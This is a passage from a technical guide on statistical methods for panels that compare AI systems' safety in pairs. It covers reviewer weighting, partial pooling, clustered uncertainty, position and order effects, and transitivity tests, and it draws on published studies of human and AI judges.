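The weights in step 2 depend on which answer the rater gave. When a rater with a quality of 0.8 compares A and C, the judgement gets a weight of 0.86 if the rater picks A and 0.62 if the rater picks C, because a surprising answer is more likely to be a coin flip.

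This gives the dissenter even less weight than the coin-flipper. With strengths held at 4, 2 and 1 and 30 judgements from each reviewer, the paper's standard prior gives the coin-flipper a quality of 0.81 and the dissenter 0.49. On average, each of the coin-flipper's judgements counts for 0.78 and each of the dissenter's for 0.35.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes BT-sigma, a model for AI judges that writes the discrimination parameter as 1/σ. Each judge reports the probability that one text is better than another, once with the texts in each order, and the researchers average the two results to reduce position effects. They then fit all the scores and σ values together by maximum likelihood, counting a probability of 70% as 0.7 of a win.

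Xu and colleagues' judge-aware framework applies the same formula to AI judges' choices, counting a tie as half a win for each side. They also fit all the parameters by maximum likelihood, and they prove that with enough data the usual confidence intervals are valid if the model is correct.

### How much the weights improved the rankings

The table compares equal weights with estimated weights. The figures are not comparable between rows, because the measures differ.

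| Judges and task | Measure | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened people, image quality | How often the best item came first | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened people, image quality | How often the best item came first | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| 8 AI judges, news summaries | Rank correlation with people | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| 8 AI judges, chat replies | Rank correlation with people | 0.585 | 0.598 |
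| 8 AI judges of mixed quality, language models | Rank correlation with a full-data ranking | 0.832 | 0.921 |

The first two rows come from Aczel and colleagues, who had people compare 28 image compression models and checked the results against an official leaderboard. Screened raters had passed tests of colour vision and contrast sensitivity. The two groups made about the same number of comparisons, and screening helped far more than weighting. Even for the unscreened group, weighting raised the overall ranking's correlation with the leaderboard only from 0.837 to 0.843.

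Some of BBQ's advantage probably comes from how it handles uncertain scores. With both groups combined, BBQ ranked the best item first 99% of the time, compared with 75% for the equal-weight model. But the paper's appendix shows that a stronger prior on the scores brings the equal-weight model above 99% too, while making its overall ranking slightly worse. Aczel and colleagues disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the study.

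Qian and colleagues found consistent but small gains from weighting judges. The best of their eight judges, Gemma-2-9B, alone reached a correlation of 0.504 with human ratings of the summaries, practically the same as the weighted jury's 0.505. People usually give a choice rather than a probability, so the results for yes-or-no answers are more relevant to a safety panel. For those answers, weighting raised the average of the published correlations from 0.473 to 0.483 for summaries and from 0.573 to 0.602 for chat replies.

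The reference ranking behind the large gain in the last row favours the weighted result, because Xu and colleagues took it from their own weighted model, fitted to all the data. For data from Chatbot Arena, they used human votes as an outside reference, and weighting raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. They also point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have put it. But its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and the 95% interval around GPT-4's score was 0.43 wide.

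### What carries over to a small expert panel

A panel of safety experts probably resembles the screened raters more than the unscreened ones, so weighting the reviewers should help only a little. Aczel and colleagues also analysed image comparisons from only five people, probably researchers, who each made over 3,300 judgements. Equal and estimated weights both put the best item first every time, but estimated weights gave a slightly worse overall ranking (0.936, against 0.946 for equal weights).

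Five safety reviewers could not make that many judgements. In the invented plan for three systems, each reviewer makes 30. Even if the scores were known exactly, the 95% interval for a reviewer whose true d is 1 would run from about 0.14 to 1.86. Narrowing it to 0.8–1.2 would take roughly 550 judgements from that reviewer, or 92 hours at ten minutes each.

Xu and colleagues' warning about overconfidence applies to people as well as AI judges. In their simulations, judges differed in noise, and the equal-weight model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew. The judge-aware model's intervals contained them about 95% of the time. But if reviewers share one set of scores and each judges every pair equally often, a safer system still wins more comparisons in the long run, however much the reviewers differ in noise. Equal weights therefore distort the distances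 between systems but not their ranking.

None of the three methods accounts for reviewers who share a bias. If most reviewers on a panel trained in the same organisation and overlook the same danger, they will agree with each other and get high weights.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between giving every reviewer the same d and estimating each reviewer's d separately. The analyst assumes that the panel's d values come from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data, which makes this a hierarchical model. A reviewer's estimate is close to the panel average if they have little data and close to their own results if they have a lot. The prior in Aczel and colleagues' method has a similar effect, but its strength is chosen in advance.

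Suppose the d values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one reviewer's 30 judgements alone suggest a d of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.39. The reviewer's own result gets the weight

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.39²) = 0.37,

so the partially pooled estimate is 1 − 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.81. With 300 judgements the standard error would be 0.12, and the estimate would be 0.57. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of d, which keeps it positive, but the principle is the same.

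The spread is hard to estimate with few reviewers. Even if the analyst knew every d exactly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five reviewers, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with 30. The data can mostly determine the spread with 30 reviewers, but with five it is better to take the spread from earlier panels, or to try several plausible values and report how much the ranking changes.

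### Letting the scores differ

To represent reviewers who weigh risks differently, the model needs scores that vary between people:

s_rA = s_A + u_rA.

Here s_A is the panel's average score for A, and u_rA is reviewer r's departure from it. Partial pooling also works for these departures, which are drawn from a distribution centred on zero. If reviewers' gaps between A and C average 1.39, with an invented standard deviation of 1, about 8% of reviewers truly consider C safer, and the model treats their votes for C as opinions rather than errors.

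If reviewers' scores could differ from each other without limit, d would be impossible to estimate, because doubling a reviewer's d has the same effect as doubling all the gaps between that reviewer's scores. We can separate the two effects only by assuming that reviewers' scores resemble each other. For a small expert panel, it makes sense to let scores vary by reviewer but keep one d for everyone, then use repeated judgements to look for unusually noisy reviewers.

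A model can also give each group its own scores, which requires less data. Suppose cybersecurity specialists judged A safer than B in 14 of 15 comparisons and physicians did so in six of 15. The total is again 20 of 30, but the panel average of 67% describes neither group. If both groups had the same choice probability and the judgements were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 200 studies. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results, because afterwards there will almost always be some way to divide the panel that looks meaningful. When groups rank the systems differently, the majority's choices can form a loop, as "Testing transitivity" explains.

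Reviewers could also score each transcript on a few criteria, such as harmful detail and quality of refusal. Kitch and Shah's approach would then help show whether a dissenter noticed different things or weighed the same things differently.

### Clustering makes results less certain

Differences between reviewers also widen the uncertainty of a simple win rate. In the GPT-5 system card, 25 red teamers judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, with an interval of 1.4 percentage points either side. An interval of that width corresponds to

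n = 1.96² × 0.651 × 0.349 / 0.014² ≈ 4,450

independent judgements, or about 178 per red teamer.

If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between any two judgements by the same red teamer, the earlier formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives a factor of 1 + 177 × 0.05 = 9.85. The half-width would grow by the square root of that factor, from 1.4 to about 4.4 points, giving an interval of 60.7% to 69.5%. The result would still clearly favour gpt-5-thinking, but the 4,450 judgements would carry only as much information as about 450 independent ones.

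Even a correlation of 0.05 means that individual red teamers' choice probabilities have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is plausible for people with backgrounds as different as intelligence and law enforcement. Collecting more judgements from the same 25 people would barely reduce the half-width, which would only fall to 4.2 points even with an unlimited number of judgements. Recruiting more people would reduce it much more.

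This calculation may not match what OpenAI did, because the card gives no details of how OpenAI normalised the ratings. If the published interval already allows for differences between users, widening it again would count those differences twice.

### Resampling by reviewer

An analyst with the raw data doesn't need to assume a correlation. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and repeating the analysis on each. Drawing individual judgements would treat them as independent, so the analyst should draw whole reviewers:

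1. Draw as many reviewers as the panel has, at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the judgements of each reviewer drawn, as many times as that reviewer appears.
3. Refit the model and record the scores, or the win rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

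Aczel and colleagues resampled raters in this way, 10,000 times for most of their data sets.

Suppose the three reviewers in the invented plan each made ten comparisons, and picked A over B in ten, seven and three of them. A's win rate is then 67%. Treating the 30 judgements as independent gives a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, while resampling by reviewer gives 16.6.

Resampling reviewers still gives too low a standard error when the panel is small. It shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((R − 1)/R), where R is the number of reviewers, so the result is 18% too low with three reviewers, 11% with five and 2% with 30. With five reviewers, the analyst should correct for this and calculate the 95% interval using 2.78 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, because five people give only a rough idea of how much reviewers vary. The analyst can also refit the model without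 each reviewer in turn to see whether the ranking depends on one person.

Judgements can also cluster by case. If several reviewers judge the same ten transcripts, resampling reviewers accounts for uncertainty from the choice of reviewers but not from the choice of transcripts. A claim about how the systems behave in general requires resampling cases too.

### Whether to down-weight noisy reviewers

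The statistical case for down-weighting noisy reviewers is strong when all reviewers agree on what safety means and differ only in how carefully they judge. A reviewer who chooses at random then adds noise but no information, and giving their judgements full weight makes real differences between systems harder to detect. Reviewers' time is expensive, so getting the same precision from fewer judgements is valuable.

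Down-weighting reviewers can remove disagreement as well as noise. In the invented panel of 30 error-free reviewers described earlier, six ranked C safest, then B, then A. Dropping those six changes the result for A over C from 24–6 to 24–0, and a developer reading it would conclude that the experts were unanimous.

Qian and colleagues argue that BT-sigma can favour a consistent minority because it measures internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority. In their data, 1/σ correlated strongly with how rarely a judge's preferences formed loops (0.90 on the summaries), and less strongly with the judge's accuracy (0.72). But the model measures consistency only against the shared scores, so a consistent minority gains weight if the majority is noisy enough for the minority to shape those scores, and loses weight if the majority is also consistent. Qian and colleagues accept that,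 without a known right answer, their method cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

That is a serious limitation in safety work, where one specialist may be the only person to recognise a danger. If only the virologist on a panel of ten sees that an answer supplies a missing step for growing a pathogen, her judgements on such cases will look like errors.

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that whether disagreement is noise depends partly on the question. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is error because there is one right answer, while disagreement about whether language is sexist is informative because people draw on their beliefs and experience to decide. Safety comparisons involve both kinds of question. Reviewers may disagree about whether an answer contains working instructions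 for a poison, which is a matter of fact, and about whether that is worse than encouraging self-harm, which is partly a matter of values.

Kraus and Kroll also retell a story about researchers who put too much emphasis on agreeing with each other when classifying violence on television. They did agree, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

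A safety panel should reduce noise before weighting reviewers. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions, and the image study suggests that choosing reviewers well can matter more than any later correction. If the developer still wants to down-weight a reviewer, it should look for mistakes on planted pairs, where the two transcripts are identical except that one contains a dangerous instruction, or for frequent reversals on pairs the reviewer had called far apart. Disagreement with the panel should not be the reason. Reversals on close pairs aren't enough either, because careful reviewers make them too.

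Reviewers who disagree with the others but make the same judgements when asked again should keep their full weight, and the developer should ask for their reasons and report their ranking separately. The developer should also decide the rule for down-weighting reviewers before seeing which system it favours, and publish the equal-weight ranking next to the weighted one.

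## Testing whether the order of presentation changes the answer

Some apparent noise or disagreement among reviewers may come from how the study presented its comparisons. Reviewers may have a habit of choosing the transcript on the left, which is a position effect. Their judgments may also depend on where a comparison falls in the session, which is a sequence effect, because they tire, learn what to look for, or are influenced by the previous case. The two effects need separate tests because swapping the transcripts within a pair doesn't change when reviewers see that pair, and shuffling the cases doesn't change which transcript is on the left.

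### Adding a position term

To measure a position effect, the analyst adds one parameter, g, to the choice model. With the noise parameter set to 1,

P(A over B) = F(s_A − s_B + g) when A is first,

P(A over B) = F(s_A − s_B − g) when A is second.

A positive g means reviewers favour the system presented first, and a negative g means they favour the second. If two systems are equally safe, the one presented first wins with probability F(g).

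Suppose, in an invented example, that reviewers compare A and B 40 times and pick A in 16 of the 20 comparisons where it comes first, but in only 10 of the 20 where it comes second. In the logistic model, 80% corresponds to 1.386 and 50% to 0, so

s_A − s_B + g = 1.386 and s_A − s_B − g = 0.

Half the sum of the two equations gives a score gap of 0.693, and half their difference gives a g of 0.693, so position matters as much here as the score gap between A and B. This is a large effect, since reviewers with this g would pick the first of two equally safe systems two thirds of the time.

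The 40 judgements barely detect it. The standard error of g is

½ × √(1/(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 1/(20 × 0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.36,

which gives a z value of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.053. A likelihood-ratio test on the same counts gives 0.044, so whether the result counts as significant depends on the choice of test. The 95% interval for g runs from about 0 to 1.4, or from no position effect to picking the first of two equally safe systems 80% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size takes about 84 judgements.

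Pairs can share the same g, which helps a small study. The invented plan for three systems has 90 first judgements with balanced positions. If those judgements were independent, the plan would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.693.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, traces the term to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The term represents home advantage in sport and the advantage of playing white in chess. In Davidson and Beaver's model, the effect multiplies a competitor's strength, which is the same as adding g to the score. In the example, being first doubles a system's strength. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package*, an advantage of multiplying is that the effect's size does not depend on the competitors' strengths. Standard software, including the package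 described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), fits the term.

Glickman objects that a constant order effect may not fit every pair. Strong chess players may exploit the white pieces better than weak players do, so he lets the order effect vary with the average strength of the two players. His evidence for this was only suggestive, even with 11,802 decisive tournament games.

The evidence from AI models is clearer. *Fragile preferences* reports that models choosing between colours or résumés tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. In the colour task, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two quality tiers and the second in the bottom two. A single g estimated across all pairs would average these opposite effects and could be near zero. A safety panel could check for the same problem by estimating g separately for pairs of transcripts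 where both look harmless and pairs where both look dangerous.

### Comparing unchanged and swapped repeats

A reviewer who changes an answer when two transcripts swap sides may be influenced by the transcripts' positions or may just be inconsistent. *Disability Weights for Chronic Mercury Intoxication Resulting from Gold Mining Activities* describes a survey in which each participant answered one question twice, with the order reversed the second time. This design cannot separate the two explanations, but the mix of unchanged and swapped repeats recommended earlier can.

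Let p₁ be the probability of picking A when it is first and p₂ the probability when it is second. If repeated answers are independent, and the unchanged repeats have A first half the time, then

match rate on unchanged repeats − match rate on swapped repeats = (p₁ − p₂)².

In the invented example, the match rates would be 59% and 50%. The difference, 0.09, is the square of 0.3, which is how much A's probability of being chosen changes when it moves from second to first. Because this change is squared, a large position effect can produce a small difference in match rates.

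*Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this design with two AI models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B. The models chose the safer-looking of two generated images of a Seoul street, which differed only in whether the street had no robot, a delivery robot or a humanoid. Each model answered as 500 invented people. For each pair of robot conditions, each persona repeated one comparison in both the original and the swapped arrangement. Overall, Qwen made the same choice in 81% of unchanged repeats and 74% of swapped ones, and Gemma in 82% and 75%. The last column below gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in choice probability, calculated by applying the formula to the published rates.

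| Comparison | Model | Unchanged | Swapped | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot and delivery robot | Qwen | 65% | 52% | 36 points |
| No robot and delivery robot | Gemma | 71% | 61% | 32 points |
| No robot and humanoid | Qwen | 84% | 77% | 26 points |
| No robot and humanoid | Gemma | 81% | 73% | 28 points |
| Delivery robot and humanoid | Qwen | 93% | 93% | 0 points |
| Delivery robot and humanoid | Gemma | 94% | 92% | 14 points |

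The typical change was therefore about 26 points, even though the overall drop was 7 points. The formula assumes independence, which is reasonable here because each answer was a separate random draw from a model with no memory of the earlier one.

Position may still have mattered in the last comparison. Both models chose the humanoid over the delivery robot only about 5% of the time, which left position little room to change the answer. A g of 0.75 would move an even choice by 36 percentage points but an option chosen 4% of the time by only about 6, and in the second case the match rates would differ by less than half a point. Jang and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people, but each person saw each comparison only once, so the study doesn't show how swapping the order would have affected their answers.

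Comparing match rates is an inefficient way to detect a position effect that always favours the same side. In the invented example, reliably telling 59% from 50% would take over 900 repeats, whereas detecting g directly takes 84 ordinary judgements. But comparing match rates also detects effects that cancel out across the panel. If half the reviewers lean left and half lean right, the panel's average g is zero, but their answers still match less often after a swap.

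The changed answers can also show whether a reviewer favours one position. A reviewer who sees a pair in both arrangements and contradicts themselves has picked either the first position twice or the second position twice. Noise alone would produce the two about equally often. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges picked the first position in both arrangements in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap.

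### Evidence from human judges

No published study appears to have tested human AI safety reviewers for position effects, and there is little evidence on experts in other fields. The nearest comparison is *Directionality in Aesthetic Judgments and Performance Evaluation* (Loffing, Nickel and Hagemann, 2017), in which 48 gymnastics judges and 48 lay people picked the more beautiful of two pictures. The lay people preferred movement from left to right over the same movement mirrored, but the judges did not. This bias concerns the direction of movement within a picture, not the picture's position in the pair, so the result only suggests that expertise can protect against the influence of irrelevant features of a display.

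Large surveys of lay people provide better tests. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, asked 3,994 Dutch adults which of two people with different health problems was healthier. The survey repeated one comparison 13 questions later, in the same order for about half the participants and in reverse order for the rest. Participants made the same choice in 74.1% of unchanged repeats and 72.7% of reversed ones.

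With about 2,000 participants in each group, the difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. A position effect is still possible, because the upper end of the 95% interval is about 4 points, which would mean a typical change of 20 points in choice probability. In a similar European survey, *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, the match rates were 78% and 73%, which implies a change of about 22 points. The descriptions in these surveys were short. Reviewers of long transcripts may depend more on position because they tire before the second one, or less because they study both carefully.

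One reason for the lack of expert studies may be that people remember pairs they have already seen. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested position bias only in AI judges because human annotators might recall a pair when it returned in reverse order. The paper calls this a dilemma for future research. But estimating g doesn't require repeats. If a study randomises positions and records them, each reviewer can see each pair just once, and the analyst can still compare how often A wins from each side. Researchers could run this test on existing data from any human comparison study with such records.

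### Evidence from AI safety judges

To test AI judges of safety, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 language models 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The models chose the safer answer or declared a tie. The table shows results for five of the models. The first column of figures is the net preference for a position when the two answers were identical, and the second is the change in win rates due to position when the answers came from different systems. Positive figures favour the first position. The last column is the share of votes that changed when the researchers repeated the same comparison.

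| Judge | Identical answers | Different answers | Votes changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | −23 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 18 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Command R | −36 | 0 | 1.6% |

A study that only repeated unchanged comparisons would have found Claude 3 Haiku extremely reliable, but moving a system from one position to the other could change that system's win rate by 29 points. The occasional changes on reruns mostly cancelled out, moving no judge's win rates by more than 0.6 points. A position effect, however, shifts win rates in the same direction no matter how many judgements the study collects.

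Judgements of identical answers poorly predicted the position effect on pairs of different answers. GPT-4o mini recognised nearly all identical pairs as ties but still favoured the second position when the answers differed. Llama 3 8B did roughly the opposite. A human panel that includes a few identical pairs, as recommended earlier, should therefore use them to find faults in the procedure, and should estimate g from ordinary comparisons.

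The judges are old models, and the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones. Its direction also varied between judges, so results from AI models give no basis for predicting which side, if any, a human safety reviewer would favour.

### What to do about a position effect

Balancing positions is the simplest remedy for position bias and should be standard. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared balanced, random and fixed orders for the options in AI judges' scoring rubrics, with ten judgements per item for each type of order. Scores from balanced orders agreed with human ratings detectably better than scores from fixed orders in eight of 12 combinations of judge and data set, and detectably worse in none. The improvements were mostly where the position bias was strong.

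Even when the order is balanced, the position effect still influences individual judgements and pulls win rates towards 50%. In the invented example, A wins 26 of 40 comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.62 instead of 0.693. The stronger the position effect, the more a balanced study understates the difference between systems.

Modelling g corrects this and estimates the size of the position effect. It also makes the standard error of the score gap somewhat larger (0.36 instead of 0.33 in the example) and requires assuming that g is the same for all pairs. Modelling g can also help when positions are unbalanced. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fitted a position term to GPT-4's judgements in MT-Bench, a test that compares chatbots. One model, claude-v1, had appeared second much more often than first, so without the term,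 part of the position effect would have counted towards its score.

Katoch and colleagues estimated the term at −0.165, a slight preference for the second position. They say the result confirms a bias, but the printed 95% interval, from −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval ending at −0.076 would exclude zero and be centred on the estimate, like their interval for the length effect.

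*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) took a third approach. Its AI judges compared answers for how well they followed a set of values, seeing each pair in both orders. If a judge preferred a different answer in each order, the researchers recorded a tie. If it declared a tie in only one order, they kept both results unchanged.

This stops contradictory answers from counting in favour of either system, but it also counts much ordinary noise as indifference. A reviewer like the one in the invented example would contradict themselves on half of all swapped repeats. Even with no position effect, a reviewer who picks A two thirds of the time would contradict themselves on 44% of them. The method also doubles the number of judgements, and reviewers may remember the first arrangement when they see the second.

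Treating ties differently also changes the scale of the scores. The table gives the expected results for the reviewer in the invented example, whose true score gap is 0.693.

| Design and analysis | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| A always first, position ignored | 1.39 |
| Positions balanced, position ignored | 0.62 |
| Positions balanced, g in the model | 0.69 |
| Contradictions recorded as ties, Davidson's model | 1.39 |
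| Contradictions recorded as ties, each counted as half a win | 0.62 |

Davidson's model doubles the gap because it compares only the consistent answers, in which A wins four times as often as B. The ranking is still correct, but the scores cannot be compared with those from single judgements.

Chang and colleagues also had judges write a reflection on each answer separately before comparing the two. This reduced contradictory pairs from about 32% to 21%, averaged over the five judges they tested. It did not help equally with every bias. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from favouring the second position to favouring the first. Human reviewers could do something similar by noting the main risks in each transcript before choosing, although this would make every comparison take longer.

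For a safety panel, it is best to balance positions, include g in the model, and keep every original answer. Recording contradictions as ties makes more sense for AI judges, which can easily judge a pair again without remembering their first answer.

### Fatigue, learning and carry-over

The best evidence on how order affects experts' judgments comes from medical examinations. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a research review, reports that examiners give borderline candidates lower marks after seeing good performances than after seeing poor ones. Examiners also show little awareness of this effect.

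Paired comparisons should be less vulnerable to this contrast effect than marks. If an alarming case makes the next two transcripts both look milder, the shift cancels out when a reviewer chooses between them. It would still affect a separate judgement of whether each transcript is acceptable, so the absolute check recommended earlier also needs a randomised order. Contrast can also arise between items on the same screen. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), where people scored several translations at once, a stronger translation lowered the scores of the others by an average of half a point, which the paper calls a very small effect.

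Evidence that task order matters is weaker. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* compared three ways of presenting cases, with and without an AI diagnosis. In one comparison, the number of correct diagnoses differed between viewing a format first and viewing it third (p = 0.035). In another, it differed between second and third (p = 0.018). These were two significant results among several after-the-fact comparisons, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Order had no detectable effect on how often the optometrists agreed with the AI.

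To test for sequence effects, the analyst can extend the choice model:

P(A over B) = F((1 + bt)(s_A − s_B) + gx + hy).

Here x is 1 if A is first and −1 if it is second. The variable t is the comparison's place in the session, from −1 for the first to 1 for the last. The variable y is 1 if the reviewer's previous choice was on the side where A now appears, and −1 if it was on the other side.

The trend term b shows whether choices become more or less decisive during a session. If b is −0.2, a reviewer who picks A over C 80% of the time in the middle of a session would pick A 84% of the time at the start and 75% at the end. Fatigue could cause such a decline, and learning could cause a rise. A trend in g would show whether reviewers increasingly click on one side as they tire.

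The previous-answer term h measures a habit of repeating the same side or alternating. Pooling reviewers who favour different sides can look like a habit of repeating, even when nobody's answer depends on the last one. Suppose reviewers pick the left in 60 of 100 comparisons after choosing left, and in 40 of 100 after choosing right. If the systems' positions are random, h is about 0.41 with a standard error of 0.14, which looks like clear evidence of a habit. But if half the panel always has a 70% chance of picking left and the other half a 30% chance, the panel picks left 58% of the time after a left and 42% after a right, which is nearly the same pattern. The analyst should therefore give each reviewer their own g before interpreting h.

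The analyst can compare the reviewers' win rates, position effects and reversals between the first and last thirds of a session, which avoids assuming that any change is steady. But detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in how often reviewers pick the higher-scoring system takes about 290 independent judgements in each third, several times what the invented plan would provide.

All these tests depend on a random order of cases. If the hardest cases come last, their difficulty will look like reviewer fatigue. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) also discusses schedules that balance positions and equalise carry-over from one comparison to the next. With a small panel, it is easier to give each reviewer a separate random order, but a balanced schedule can avoid unlucky sequences.

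Earlier tasks in the session can also affect the answers. In *Does technique matter*, a pilot study of ways to weight decision criteria, people distinguished less between criteria in paired comparisons if they had already used another weighting method. A safety panel should therefore make its comparisons before any scoring task in every session.

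## Testing transitivity

A single ranking can describe a reviewer's preferences only if those preferences are transitive. If a reviewer truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, and which system comes first in the fitted ranking can depend on how often the study compared each pair. A reviewer with a clear ranking and some noise in their judgments will also produce such loops, so finding them in the data doesn't prove that the reviewer's preferences are circular.

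### Counting loops

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a simple measure in 1940, for a single reviewer who has judged every pair once. It counts circular triads, the sets of three systems whose judgements form a loop. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to AI judges and give the formula. With n systems, of which system i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

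T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of sets of three systems. The sum counts the transitive sets, because each transitive set has exactly one system that beats the other two, and a system with s_i wins beats both systems in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 pairs.

The coefficient of consistency compares T with the largest number of circular triads that n systems can have:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

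where T_max is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of systems and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number. The coefficient is 1 if there are no loops and 0 if there are as many as possible.

Suppose a reviewer compares every pair of five systems, and the systems win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the ten triads (sets of three systems), 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 are transitive, so two are circular. Five systems can have at most five circular triads, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

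A coefficient of 0.6 is hardly better than guessing. If a reviewer flipped a coin for each comparison, the three comparisons among any three systems would have eight equally likely outcomes, two of them circular. Five systems form ten triads, so the reviewer would average 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. The reviewer would have two or fewer circular triads, and so a coefficient of at least 0.6, 47% of the time.

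| Number of systems | Coin-flipper's average coefficient | Coin-flipper's chance of no loops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 1 in 10 million |

A reviewer therefore has to compare every pair among at least six systems before a record without loops is significant evidence against guessing. The table also shows why coefficients from studies with different numbers of systems are not comparable.

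When there are many systems, reviewers don't need to judge every pair. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if the study picks pairs at random, the share of loops among complete sets of three, where the reviewer has judged all three pairs, is an unbiased estimate of the share among all sets. But a reviewer who judges half the pairs of ten systems will complete only about 15 of the 120 sets.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that the number of loops is a poor measure of how far someone is from being transitive. They imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one loop and preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, although changing one answer would restore a perfect ranking in either case. With ten AI systems, one wrong click when comparing the safest with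 the most dangerous would create eight loops, while one between neighbours in the ranking would create none.

### Noise also produces loops

In the running example, the choice probabilities are two thirds for A over B, two thirds for B over C and 80% for A over C. The scores behind them are perfectly ordered. If the judgements are independent, the chance that one pass through the three pairs forms a loop is

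(2/3 × 2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 0.8) = 0.178.

A pass through the three comparisons is circular if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three results are reversed. Multiplying the three choice probabilities for each loop and adding the two products gives an expected 17.8% of circular passes, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin flip.

The invented plan for three systems has 30 passes, because three reviewers each judge all three pairs on ten cases. It should produce about five loops even though the scores are perfectly ordered. Reviewers who guessed at random would average 7.5 loops, but they would produce five or fewer about a fifth of the time, so five loops would not rule out guessing. The systems' win totals in the same data are much stronger evidence against guessing, which would produce totals that uneven in only about one study in 10,000.

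Loops are common when people compare unfamiliar things. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2017), 46 listeners compared 12 synthesised sounds in pairs and said which of the two better evoked human movement. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs, and 37 of the 46 gave answers that contained at least one loop. Occasional mistakes could produce loops even in listeners without circular preferences. Each listener judged all three pairs in about 20 sets of three sounds, and someone with a fixed ranking who errs on a tenth of all pairs would average nearly two loops in that many sets. Crispino and colleagues modelled the loops as mistakes around a personal ranking. One version of their model makes mistakes equally likely on every pair, and another makes them more likely when the sounds are similar.

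Researchers who expect a particular loop sometimes test whether it occurs more often than its reverse. This test can also mislead. Suppose a reviewer truly ranks A first, B second and C third, and errs on a tenth of judgements for every pair. The loop of A over B, B over C and C over A requires one error and occurs in 8.1% of passes. The reverse loop requires two errors and occurs in 0.9%. The first loop is nine times as common as its reverse, even though the reviewer's preferences are transitive.

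Repeating all three comparisons is more informative. The same reviewer would show the more common loop on both passes only 0.7% of the time, whereas a reviewer with the same error rate whose true preferences formed that loop would do so 53% of the time.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

Because single judgements are noisy, many researchers test transitivity on choice probabilities. They start with three systems for which P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half, and then set a minimum for P(A over C). *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of roundworms choosing between odours, uses the three standard versions:

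- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

The Bradley-Terry model is even stricter. It requires the odds of preferring A to C to equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C.

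| Condition | P(A over C) if the others are 0.7 and 0.6 | P(A over C) if both others are 0.9 | Share of random probabilities that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 | 75% |
| Moderate | at least 0.6 | at least 0.9 | 50% |
| Strong | at least 0.7 | at least 0.9 | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 0.78 | exactly 0.99 | 0% |

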